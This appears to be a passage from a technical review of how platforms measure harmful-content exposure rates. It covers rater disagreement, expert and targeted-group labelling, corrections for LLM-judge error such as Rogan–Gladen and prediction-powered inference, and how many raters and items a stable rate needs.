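Another option is to give disputed items to someone with more authority. Kraus and Kroll describe versions in which raters discuss each disagreement or an extra person decides independently. In the main example, if two raters label each exposure and a third person from the same population settles any split, the rate is 0.19%, the same as with a majority of three. If the third person is instead an expert who considers all the contested exposures harmful, the rate rises to 0.30%. An expert who considers them all harmless lowers it to 0.14%. One person's opinion can therefore double the reported rate.

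Pandya and colleagues compared expert and majority labels for sexism in about 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, each labeled by three raters. On the basic question of whether a post was sexist, the two matched for 96.6% of posts. If the experts accepted every unanimous label, this implies that raters split on about 18% of posts and that the experts sided with the majority on about four in five of those.

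Expert and majority labels differed more over the type of sexism, matching for 84.4% of posts when there were 11 categories. Five categories that the researchers considered both subtle and more harmful, such as dehumanisation and threats, made up 12.0% of expert labels, 10.9% of majority labels and 26.1% of minority labels. An expert can preserve a judgement that most raters miss, but Pandya and colleagues warn that the final labels will also reflect the expert's biases.

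### Asking the targeted group

Members of the group that a post attacks may judge its harm better than a general expert can. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that these people bear the consequences and usually have the most relevant experience. Since they may be a small part of any panel, the paper describes a system for predicting their ratings. One language model identifies the group that a comment targets. A second predicts how a particular person would rate the comment from 0 to 4, using that person's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online life. The system combines the two to predict how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

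Fleisig and colleagues used the comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The system's typical error in predicting the average rating from a comment's targeted group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. In predicting the ratings of individuals of all backgrounds, the system's error was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the other model. Three facts about each rater (race, social media use and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem) worked as well as a full demographic profile.

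In the main example, suppose 200 of the contested exposures attack a group that makes up 10% of raters. If 80% of its members and about 24% of everyone else call these posts harmful, the share of all raters who do so is still 30%. A majority vote of all raters would therefore count the posts as harmless, giving a rate of 0.10%. Following the majority of the targeted group instead would give a rate of 0.30%. Using the targeted group's labels could also lower the rate, since outsiders in the ModelCitizens study often flagged posts that group members considered benign.

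The main practical objection is that the software may use the wrong people's opinions. In a check of 100 comments, it identified the exact list of targeted groups for only 58%, and at least part of the list for 81%. Comments that set two groups against each other are harder still, because both could be considered the target. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that predicted opinions can become a token substitute for asking real people. They recommend using the predictions to decide which comments need more human labels.

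The effect of recruiting more members of a group depends on how labels are combined. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated teams of moderators using decisions by 16,221 Americans about whether to remove social media comments. They measured a group's protection as the share of the toxicity it perceived that moderation removed. When one randomly chosen team member decided on each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users had less protection than other users until they held about 40% of the places on the team. When five members decided by majority vote, they had less protection until they held about 70%.

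A mean and a majority should differ in this way. A randomly chosen decision-maker gives each group influence in proportion to its size, while a majority can outvote a smaller group every time. However, Chen and Lee had to estimate many missing decisions to simulate panels of five, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing the panel openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets someone building a moderation tool choose the makeup of the panel. They fill the seats of a jury, usually twelve, by specifying traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The software predicts how each person in the dataset who fits a seat would rate a new comment. It then draws 100 juries that match the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each and reports the median jury's result. The makeup can vary with the subject, for example by seating more women to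 judge comments about women.

The predictions were more accurate than those of a standard classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. On the same 0-to-4 scale, the typical error for an individual rater fell from 0.90 to 0.61. A version that used only raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning individual habits. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, which nearly closed the gap with other groups.

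Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from those of the standard classifier, mostly on comments that people had already disagreed about. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of labelling practices, attributes this change to the composition of the juries. But the juries also used a different, more accurate prediction model, which would probably have changed some verdicts even with the original mix of raters. The 13.6% also combines changes in both directions, so it cannot show how much a harmful exposure rate would change.

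A company could also misuse this setting by choosing a jury that produces the rate it wants. For the 200 posts in the earlier example, a typical jury with four members of the targeted group would cast five of its twelve votes for "harmful", and one with eight would cast seven. This would raise the rate from 0.10% to 0.30%. Gordon and colleagues recognise that a practitioner could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the composition of any jury in use, but do not say who should choose it.

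## Can a rate be corrected for labelling error?

A company can correct a harmful exposure rate if it knows how often its labeller errs when judged against an agreed reference standard. When harm is rare, a small uncertainty about the false positive rate can make the corrected figure almost useless. Correcting the rate also doesn't settle whose judgement should be the standard.

Call the true rate θ, the labeller's sensitivity r and its false positive rate f. The labeller marks a share r of the harmful exposures and a share f of the harmless ones, so the measured rate m is:

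m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true rate θ is 0.1%, the labeller's recall r is 0.9 and its false positive rate f is 0.1%. Of 100,000 exposures, 100 are harmful, and the labeller finds 90 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, even though the labeller labels about 99.9% of exposures correctly.

Dobi and colleagues point out that false positives distort the rate more as harm becomes rarer. When the true rate is very low, they can make the measured rate many times too high, whereas missing one harmful exposure in ten never lowers the rate by more than a tenth. With the error rates in this example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 1%. The measured rate is too high below that level and too low above it.

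Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Putting in the measured 0.19% and the correct values of r and f returns the true rate of 0.1%. In practice someone has to estimate r and f, and the answer is very sensitive to f:

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
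| 0.05% | 0.16% |
| 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 0.20% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in f can therefore more than halve the corrected rate, and an error of 0.1 points can make it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less, since assuming an r of 0.8 or 1.0 instead of 0.9 changes the corrected rate only to 0.11% or 0.09%. People would have to check roughly 15,000 harmless exposures to measure f to within about 0.05 points.

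### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run its system for more than a year. Each day it draws a random sample of the posts that people saw, favouring posts with many views and posts that its safety models rate as risky. This makes the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as it would be if posts were sampled by views alone. To correct the rate for this, Pinterest weights each post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A language model then reads the post and the policy, and returns a label, a reason and a level of confidence. Typical policy areas use between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. The labelling model is separate from the models that enforce the rules, so it won't necessarily miss the same violations.

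Before using a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with majority votes by three human reviewers, and goes ahead only if the difference is within a set tolerance. People then keep checking a random part of the daily sample. Using the same sample matters because a model may make more mistakes on popular posts. If it wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, but the wrongly flagged posts get ten times the average number of views, the false positive rate is about 1% when measured by views, instead of 0.1%.

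Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change that the measurement should detect. The first threshold is sensible because, if the model misses a tenth of violations and false positives make up a tenth of the measured rate, the errors roughly cancel and the uncorrected rate is about right. In the example above, f is more than half the measured rate, so Pinterest would apply the correction, but this is also where uncertainty about f makes the corrected rate least reliable.

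False positives push up the measured rate when harm is rare, so Pinterest treats an unexpected rise as suspect. It relabels the same posts and sends the ones that affect the rate most to specialists before accepting the rise as real.

A new labelling model can change both error rates. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single human reviewer, using labels from policy specialists as the standard. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 points lower than the reviewer's and its false positive rate 2.7 points lower, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 4 and 3.3 points higher. The 6-point difference between the two models' false positive rates is probably smaller on everyday posts, most of which should be easier to judge, but even a tenth of it would be six times a harmful exposure rate of 0.1%.

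### An interval for the corrected rate

A corrected rate needs a margin of error that covers the uncertainty about r and f as well as the sampling of exposures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide one for model judges. It requires a calibration set, a collection of items that both people and the judge have labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

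[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of exposures that only the judge labelled, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items in the calibration set. The three terms in the numerator come from uncertainty about the measured rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. The denominator magnifies all three when the judge is poor. If r is 0.6 and f is 0.4, it multiplies the variance by 25.

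Suppose that in the running example the judge labels 100,000 exposures, and the calibration set contains 15,000 harmless items and 150 harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies, then runs from roughly 0.04% to 0.16%. Uncertainty about f accounts for about three-quarters of the estimate's variance, and uncertainty about r for less than 1%. The most efficient calibration set would have around 100 harmless items per harmful one.

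Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with a weak judge, which correctly labelled 90% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. With 200 calibration items, the corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out.

The correction doesn't always save human work. If people labelled 15,000 random exposures without the judge, the interval would be about 0.05 points either way, slightly narrower than the corrected one. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that labels 99% of both harmful and harmless items correctly beats the same number of human labels only when the true rate is above about 1%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat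 human labels alone.

A judge can still be worth using if one calibration set serves many measurements, such as a year of daily rates, and the judge's error rates stay the same throughout.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different correction, prediction-powered inference, which does not require estimates of r and f. It takes the judge's rate on a large set of items and subtracts the judge's average error on a smaller set that people have also labelled.

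Suppose a judge flags 8% of 50,000 chatbot replies. People also label 500 of these replies, chosen at random, and flag 6% of them, while the judge flags 9% of the same 500. The judge's rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate is 8% minus 3 points, or 5%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

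With λ at 1, this is 6% + (8% − 9%), the same 5% as before. With λ at 0.5 it is 5.5%, and with λ at 0 it is the human rate of 6%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a judge whose labels correlate only weakly with people's gets a weight near zero.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided that people label a random part of the same data and the samples are large. The paper also compares the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons (fewer than 50 in each test). The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, and 35 to 44 with the original version. With Rogan–Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point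 scale, too wide to be of much use. Intervals from the uncorrected judge were narrow, but in some cases they missed the true value in every trial.

Without the weight λ, prediction-powered inference can be far less accurate than ignoring the judge and using only the human labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test with 100 human labels from comparisons of AI answers. The average squared error was 0.495 with the original method and 0.0014 with the human labels alone. Much of the problem was apparently the scale of the judge's scores, since a simple linear rescaling reduced the error to 0.0014.

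PPI++ also works poorly with small samples, because the weight λ is itself an estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software that stabilises the weight and does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum would be too low for rare harm. At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 15 exposures would contain nothing harmful 98.5% of the time.

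Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because a judge agrees closely with people. When agreement was "almost perfect" in his simulations with numerical scores, statistical tests on the judge's raw output were most likely to find differences that did not exist. This is probably because a very consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

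When human labels are scarce, another option is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ, r and f together, but keeps r and f within ranges that the available human labels support. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all items. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced that error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method introduces some bias if the true error rates fall outside the permitted ranges.

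### When calibration does not transfer

Calibration sets often contain much more harm than live traffic, because measuring sensitivity requires harmful examples. This can make estimates from prediction-powered inference badly wrong. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both the calibration set and live traffic, but half of the calibration items are harmful and only 2% of live exposures are. The judge flags 47.5% of the calibration set, which is 2.5 points too low, and 6.7% of live traffic. Prediction-powered inference adds the 2.5 points to the live rate and gives 9.2%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the true 2%.

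Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays accurate under such a shift as long as r and f do not change. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on where the calibration labels come from. PPI++ is better when they come from a random sample of the exposures being measured. Rogan–Gladen suits a set with extra harmful cases, but only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on those cases as on live ones.

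That condition often looks doubtful. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that a judge's decisions can depend on an answer's length, its position and whether it came from the judge's own family of models. The paper proposes adjusting the judge's confidence simultaneously for many groups of answers that share such features. Without this adjustment, a chatbot that starts writing longer replies could change the judge's error rates without becoming any more or less harmful.

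*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the resulting mistakes can be. It used two judges to compare how accurately the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but Rogan–Gladen with a single shared calibration set put it 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the results looked convincing. The judges could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but they did much better with Qwen 2.5's.

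Separate calibration for each model and PPI++ both got the direction right but exaggerated the gap, at 14.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Fiedler recommends reporting r − f, with its uncertainty, for every model compared. If the value is near zero, no correction will be reliable, and a large difference between models rules out shared calibration. Shared calibration can still mislead when these checks look acceptable. In mathematics they did, and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet it favoured Qwen 2.5 by 5.7 to 8.9 points.

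Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of data hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines peer review of scientific papers, used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often different reviewers make similar points. It assumed that the judge's error rates held for pairs of human reviewers, although the calibration set contained no such pairs, and calls this assumption "plausible but untested". The judge wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the set, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the correction turns any measured rate below 3.2% into a negative number.

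### What a judge can miss

A rate is harder to correct when the judge's sensitivity is very low than when it is moderate, and it cannot be corrected if the judge flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They ran test conversations with the chatbot and compared its automated pass-or-fail check with a full human reading of the transcripts. Most of the defects concerned service quality, such as adding an item the customer had not ordered, but some involved allergies.

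In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while the human review confirmed 23 defects. Across all batches, its sensitivity was about 18%. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. If the check had flagged 10% of conversations with a sensitivity of 20%, the true rate would be 50% with no false positives and 33% with a false positive rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues treat such figures as illustrations because they never measured the false positive rate and counted recurring kinds of problem instead of individual failures.

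The language model had flagged many of the defects. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of these described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had no category for such problems, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check used only technical failures and a few fixed rules, not those scores. Sensitivity therefore has to be measured for the whole process that produces the published label, since testing the model alone would have given a much higher figure.

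Model judges can also come close to expert opinion. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and four model judges rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the clinicians' consensus and one of the judges, GPT-4o.

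The judges' sensitivity for replies with "high potential for harm" was only 77% to 85%. The clinicians' consensus put 106 of the 450 ratings (24%) in that category, and GPT-4o put 98 (22%) there, so their overall rates were close. These totals imply that between 8 and 16 of GPT-4o's flags were false positives, a false positive rate of about 2% to 5%.

The judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel in the study, where a quarter of ratings are "harmful". If the same error rates applied to live traffic with a true harmful rate of 0.1%, the judge would report between 2% and 5%. The reported rate would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary conversations should be easier to judge than those in the study. Even so, the close match in the study is no evidence that a live rate would be right.

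Error rates also seem to depend on which chatbot is being rated. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the clinicians' was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, based on 30 conversations each. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, so its replies may have been easier to rate.

### Two standards, two corrected rates

Both r and f depend on someone's decision about which items are harmful. In the suicide study, the three clinicians split two to one on 25% of the ratings, and the majority view became the standard. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. If a judge's label matched the outvoted clinician's, it was counted as wrong, but the same label would have been correct on a panel where most clinicians held that view.

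Suppose a model judge labels all 100,000 exposures from the earlier example, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 400 are contested.

| Exposures | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Contested | 400 | 120 |
| Clearly harmless | 99,500 | 50 |
| Total | 100,000 | 260 |

The measured rate is 0.26%. Suppose the company's policy team considers the contested items harmless, but the users who saw them consider them harmful. Both positions are defensible, and each group labels a large calibration set without mistakes.

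| | Policy team's standard | Users' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100 (90%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| False positive rate | 170 of 99,900 (0.17%) | 50 of 99,500 (0.05%) |
| Corrected rate | 0.10% | 0.50% |

The judge's labels are identical in both columns, but one corrected rate is five times the other. Both calculations are correct, since each gives exactly the rate its group would report if it labelled everything. Prediction-powered inference produces the same two answers because it also measures the judge's error against whichever group's labels are used for calibration. More calibration data would narrow the interval around each rate and make the difference between them clearer.

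The corrected rate also depends on how labels are combined. If raters split over the contested items as in the earlier example, the target would be 0.19% when calibrating against majority votes by three raters, similar to Pinterest's panels, and 0.22% when calibrating against the mean of soft labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and suggest that where people disagree systematically, the quantity to estimate may have to be a distribution of human judgements.

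Under the policy team's standard, 120 of the judge's 170 false positives are contested items, so the correction mostly removes material that many people object to. Something similar may happen at Pinterest. Dobi and colleagues report that specialists who review the model's false positives usually find borderline content and rarely anything benign, and that an inflated rate therefore still reflects a worse experience for users. Pinterest counts these cases as errors because its measurement is supposed to follow the written policy. That is reasonable for checking whether the policy works, but someone who wants to know how often users see upsetting material might prefer the uncorrected rate.

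Even people working from the same written guide can produce different standards. Two annotators independently read 80 of the coffee chatbot's conversations. The first found defects in 15 and the second in 9, including 8 that both flagged. The second annotator's sensitivity is 53% when measured against the first's labels, and the first's is 89% when measured against the second's. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to oversights, which a joint review could settle. A model judge may also agree more with one group of raters than with another, so whether it looks accurate can depend on which group is used as the standard.

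Correcting a rate can be useful even when people disagree about the right standard. If Meta had its retrained reviewers relabel a stored sample, it could treat their labels as the standard, work out the old reviewers' error rates and convert its earlier figures to the new basis. Readers could then compare the two periods without knowing which reviewers were closer to the policy.

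## How many items and how many raters does a stable rate need?

Labelling more items cannot make up for having too few raters. If a company wants its rate to apply to people beyond the few who labelled the items, the number of raters often limits precision long before the number of items does. Measuring rare harms also requires a very large number of items.

The usual margin of error assumes that the items are a random sample and the labels are fixed. For a rate p measured on N items, the standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/N). If 15% of 10,000 items are harmful, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14.3% to 15.7%.

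Now suppose five people each labelled all 10,000 items, and their rates were 8%, 14%, 15%, 16% and 22%. The average is 15% and the standard deviation is 5 points. Five other people from the same population would probably have a different average. The standard error from the choice of raters is 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, however many items they label. Since five people give only a rough idea of how much raters vary, the 95% interval is about 6 points either way, from 9% to 21%.

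### Adding raters to the formula

When the same K raters label all N items, the variance of the average rate (the square of its standard error) has three parts:

variance = item variance/N + rater variance/K + interaction and residual variance/(NK)

Item variance measures how much soft labels differ between items, and rater variance measures how much raters' own rates differ. The remaining variance comes from random slips and from particular raters' reactions to particular items, such as a lenient rater who is strict about religious jokes. The formula follows from treating each label as the sum of the overall rate, an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder. The average contains N independent item effects, K independent rater effects and NK remainders, so their variances are divided by N, K and NK respectively.

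In the example, a single label has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. Suppose that 0.045 of this comes from items, 0.0025 from raters (0.05 squared) and 0.08 from interaction and slips. With 10,000 items and five raters, these sources add 0.0000045, 0.0005 and 0.0000016 to the variance of the rate, which gives a standard error of 2.25 points. Raters account for only 2% of the variance in a single label but 99% of the variance in the rate. Cutting the sample to 500 items would raise the standard error only to 2.5 points.

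Raters can account for a much larger share of the variance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models support second-language teaching, differences in how harshly raters scored accounted for 27–33% of the variance in scores.

The margin of error needs the rater term if the rate is meant to represent the judgement of trained reviewers in general, or of the public. It doesn't need the term if the company has chosen five policy specialists as its reference standard and the same five always do the labelling, because there is then no wider population of raters to allow for. The term covers only differences between raters, not mistakes they share.

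A model judge is also a rater, and often the only one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that when language models score a benchmark, collecting more items reduces the error from sampling items but not the error from the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also counts prompts, settings and scoring methods as sources of error. Even a judge that always repeats its labels can therefore produce a rate that would change under another reasonable prompt.

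### Spreading the labels over more people

In most large labelling projects, each rater labels only some of the items. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives a more general formula that covers such incomplete data, and its rater term depends on how many labels each rater supplied. The table shows the formula's results for four ways of collecting 50,000 labels, with the variances from the example and items assigned to raters at random.

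| Raters | Labels from each rater | Items | Labels per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 2.25 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.98 points |
| 500 | 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.33 points |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.27 points |

The first and third designs both put five labels on each of 10,000 items, but the third is nearly seven times as precise because it uses 500 people. To calculate a margin of error, readers therefore need to know the total number of raters and how evenly they shared the work, as well as the number of raters per item. If one person supplied half of all the labels, that person alone would contribute a standard error of 2.5 points.

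With 500 raters, the most precise design collects only one label per item. However, this design cannot show which exposures are contested or produce a majority verdict. Majority verdicts have a drawback of their own, since the expected rate based on them changes with panel size.

### Resampling items and raters

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Owen's version, which he calls the pigeonhole bootstrap, draws items and raters separately:

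1. Draw N items at random from the original N, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw K raters from the original K in the same way.
3. Collect the labels that the drawn raters gave to the drawn items. If a rater comes up twice and an item three times, that rater's label for that item counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains.
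4. Calculate the rate.
5. Repeat the process, for example 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For the first design in the table, the choice of what to resample changes the answer more than tenfold.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|
| Individual labels | 0.16 points |
| Items, each with all five labels | 0.25 points |
| Items and raters | 2.0 points |

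Resampling individual labels fails because it treats 10,000 labels from one person as if they came from 10,000 people. For Netflix's collection of 100 million film ratings, this mistake would understate the customers' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 646, based on Owen's figures.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) describes the two-way method as mildly conservative, so its intervals are usually a little too wide. With very few raters, though, they can be too narrow. By Owen's formula, the method captures only about four-fifths of the rater variance when there are five raters, which is why the table shows 2.0 points instead of 2.25. Resampling also can't show what people outside the rater sample would have said.

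### Google Research's study of rating budgets

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied how to divide a fixed number of labels between covering more items and collecting more ratings per item. They wanted to find out which of two AI models better matches human judgement, not to estimate a rate. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice to asking 1,000 diners to try one meal each or asking 20 diners to try the same 50 meals.

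The main study in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of labels. Three concerned harm: Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings of social media comments, the 350 DICES chatbot conversations, and the offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. The other two concerned tweets about jobs. The real panels were too small to test every combination of item and rater counts, so the researchers estimated how opinion varied across items in each dataset and simulated new labels.

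In the simulation, each item has its own probability of receiving each label. A human panel and model A draw their labels from those probabilities. Model B does too, but in the main results about 30% of its labels are noise. Model A is better by design, so the researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a test would detect this at the 5% significance level. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and panels from 1 to 500 raters. Each cell below gives the smallest sufficient budget, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

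| How the test compares models with people | Toxic comments | Chatbot conversations | Comments from 21 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of majority labels that match | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (2) |
| Total variation: average gap between label shares | 1,000 (120) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (140) |
| Wins: number of items on which one model is closer | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (60) |
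| KL divergence: another gap between label shares | 1,000 (200) | 1,000 (300) | 1,000 (100) |

For every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 labels. The best split between more items and more raters per item depended more on the measure than on the data. Measures that use the full spread of opinion did best with large panels, because a few ratings estimate that spread poorly. Accuracy did best with one or two ratings per harm item. Larger panels make the noisy model's majority label more likely to be right, which hides its weakness, and they leave fewer items for the comparison.

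Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. This is good advice for measuring how opinion is spread, but the accuracy results do not support it as a general rule. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also favours more items over more ratings per item, though its aim is to keep rankings stable.

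The figure of 1,000 labels also depends on an easy comparison, between a model that matches people and a much worse one whose labels are 30% noise. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study in the series, used numerical scores and smaller differences between models. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result on the average error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels.

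With 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers about eight comments. That may be enough in a simulation that draws every item from one smooth distribution, but eight real comments could not represent what people see on a platform. For the three harm datasets, the confidence intervals for accuracy, total variation and wins were also narrowest with small panels, of between one and seven ratings per item. The best design for detecting a difference between two models is therefore not always the best for measuring its size. The researchers have not yet checked their recommendations against newly collected labels. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) proposes this check.

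### Keeping track of individual raters

The budget study treated the labels as if a new set of people had rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They point out that evaluations with the usual three to five ratings per item often lack persistent rater identifiers, which analysts need to follow one person's labels across items.

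They resampled real labels in different ways instead of fitting a distribution. For DICES, where every rater labelled every conversation, one method drew items and raters separately, as in the two-way bootstrap. The other drew new raters for each item, which breaks the link between labels from the same person. With 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy (the probability of so large a difference if the models were equally good) was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second, so ignoring repeated raters made the evidence look stronger than it was.

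The toxicity raters had worked in batches, with the same people labelling all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the smallest sufficient number of labels from 500 to 2,500 when the metric was accuracy. For the average error in label shares, that number rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best panel size rose from 9 to 20 raters.

Harder comparisons needed far more labels. When only 20% of model B's labels were noise, the difference in accuracy on DICES became significant with 25,000 labels if the method ignored repeated raters, but no total up to 50,000 was enough if the method accounted for them. With average error as the measure, 2,500 labels were still enough at 100 ratings per item, so choosing a suitable measure can help more than collecting more labels.

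The toxicity results for larger panels call for some caution because each comment had only about five real raters, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same few people's labels. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. The researchers suggest that the small number of raters may explain the pattern in both.

### Rare harms

These budgets probably do not apply to live exposure rates, because harmful labels were common in the data. In the simulations, the rarer label made up about half of the toxicity labels and a third of the labels on comments from 21 countries. Even in the 2025 paper's artificial test of unbalanced yes-or-no labels, the rarer answer came up about a fifth of the time.

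At a true rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 exposures would contain nothing harmful 37% of the time. A sample of eight would contain nothing harmful 99% of the time, no matter how many people labelled it. A company would need about 100,000 random exposures to bring the standard error from item sampling down to a tenth of the rate. Sampling risky posts more often, as Pinterest does, reduces that number but not the differences between raters.

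Those differences matter more when the same people are always the strict ones. The earlier platform had 100 clearly harmful exposures and 400 contested ones in 100,000, with 30% of raters flagging each contested exposure. If each rater independently flags a random 30% of the contested exposures, all raters have individual rates close to 0.22%, and the estimate from five people labelling everything has a standard error of about 0.012 percentage points. But if three in ten raters flag all 400 and the rest flag none, individual rates are either 0.50% or 0.10%, and the standard error is about 0.083 points. A panel of five would include no strict raters 17% of the time, and would then report 0.10%.

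The expected soft labels are identical in both cases, so an analyst who has only the share of "harmful" votes on each item cannot determine which standard error is right. Rater identifiers, even anonymous codes, make it possible to work this out.

### Small demographic groups

When a rate is based on one group's judgement, only raters from that group count toward the number of raters. Suppose two groups have nine raters each, which is the number of White men in DICES, and individual raters' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group. The difference between the groups' rates would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a study could not reliably distinguish a 3-point gap from chance, even with unlimited conversations.

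A study would need about 44 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. If one group made up 5% of the population, random recruitment would take about 880 people to find 44 from that group. Recruiting by group, as DIVE did, takes far fewer. DIVE's 30 groups had about 21 members each, which helps explain why it could compare broad groups more precisely than narrow combinations of traits.

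Pandita, Welty and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work, so a total of 1,000 labels does not guarantee a stable rate for each group. Giving a small group's labels more weight can correct the mix of opinions on a panel, but it also makes the overall rate depend more on a few people.

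## Can disagreement change which safeguard looks best?

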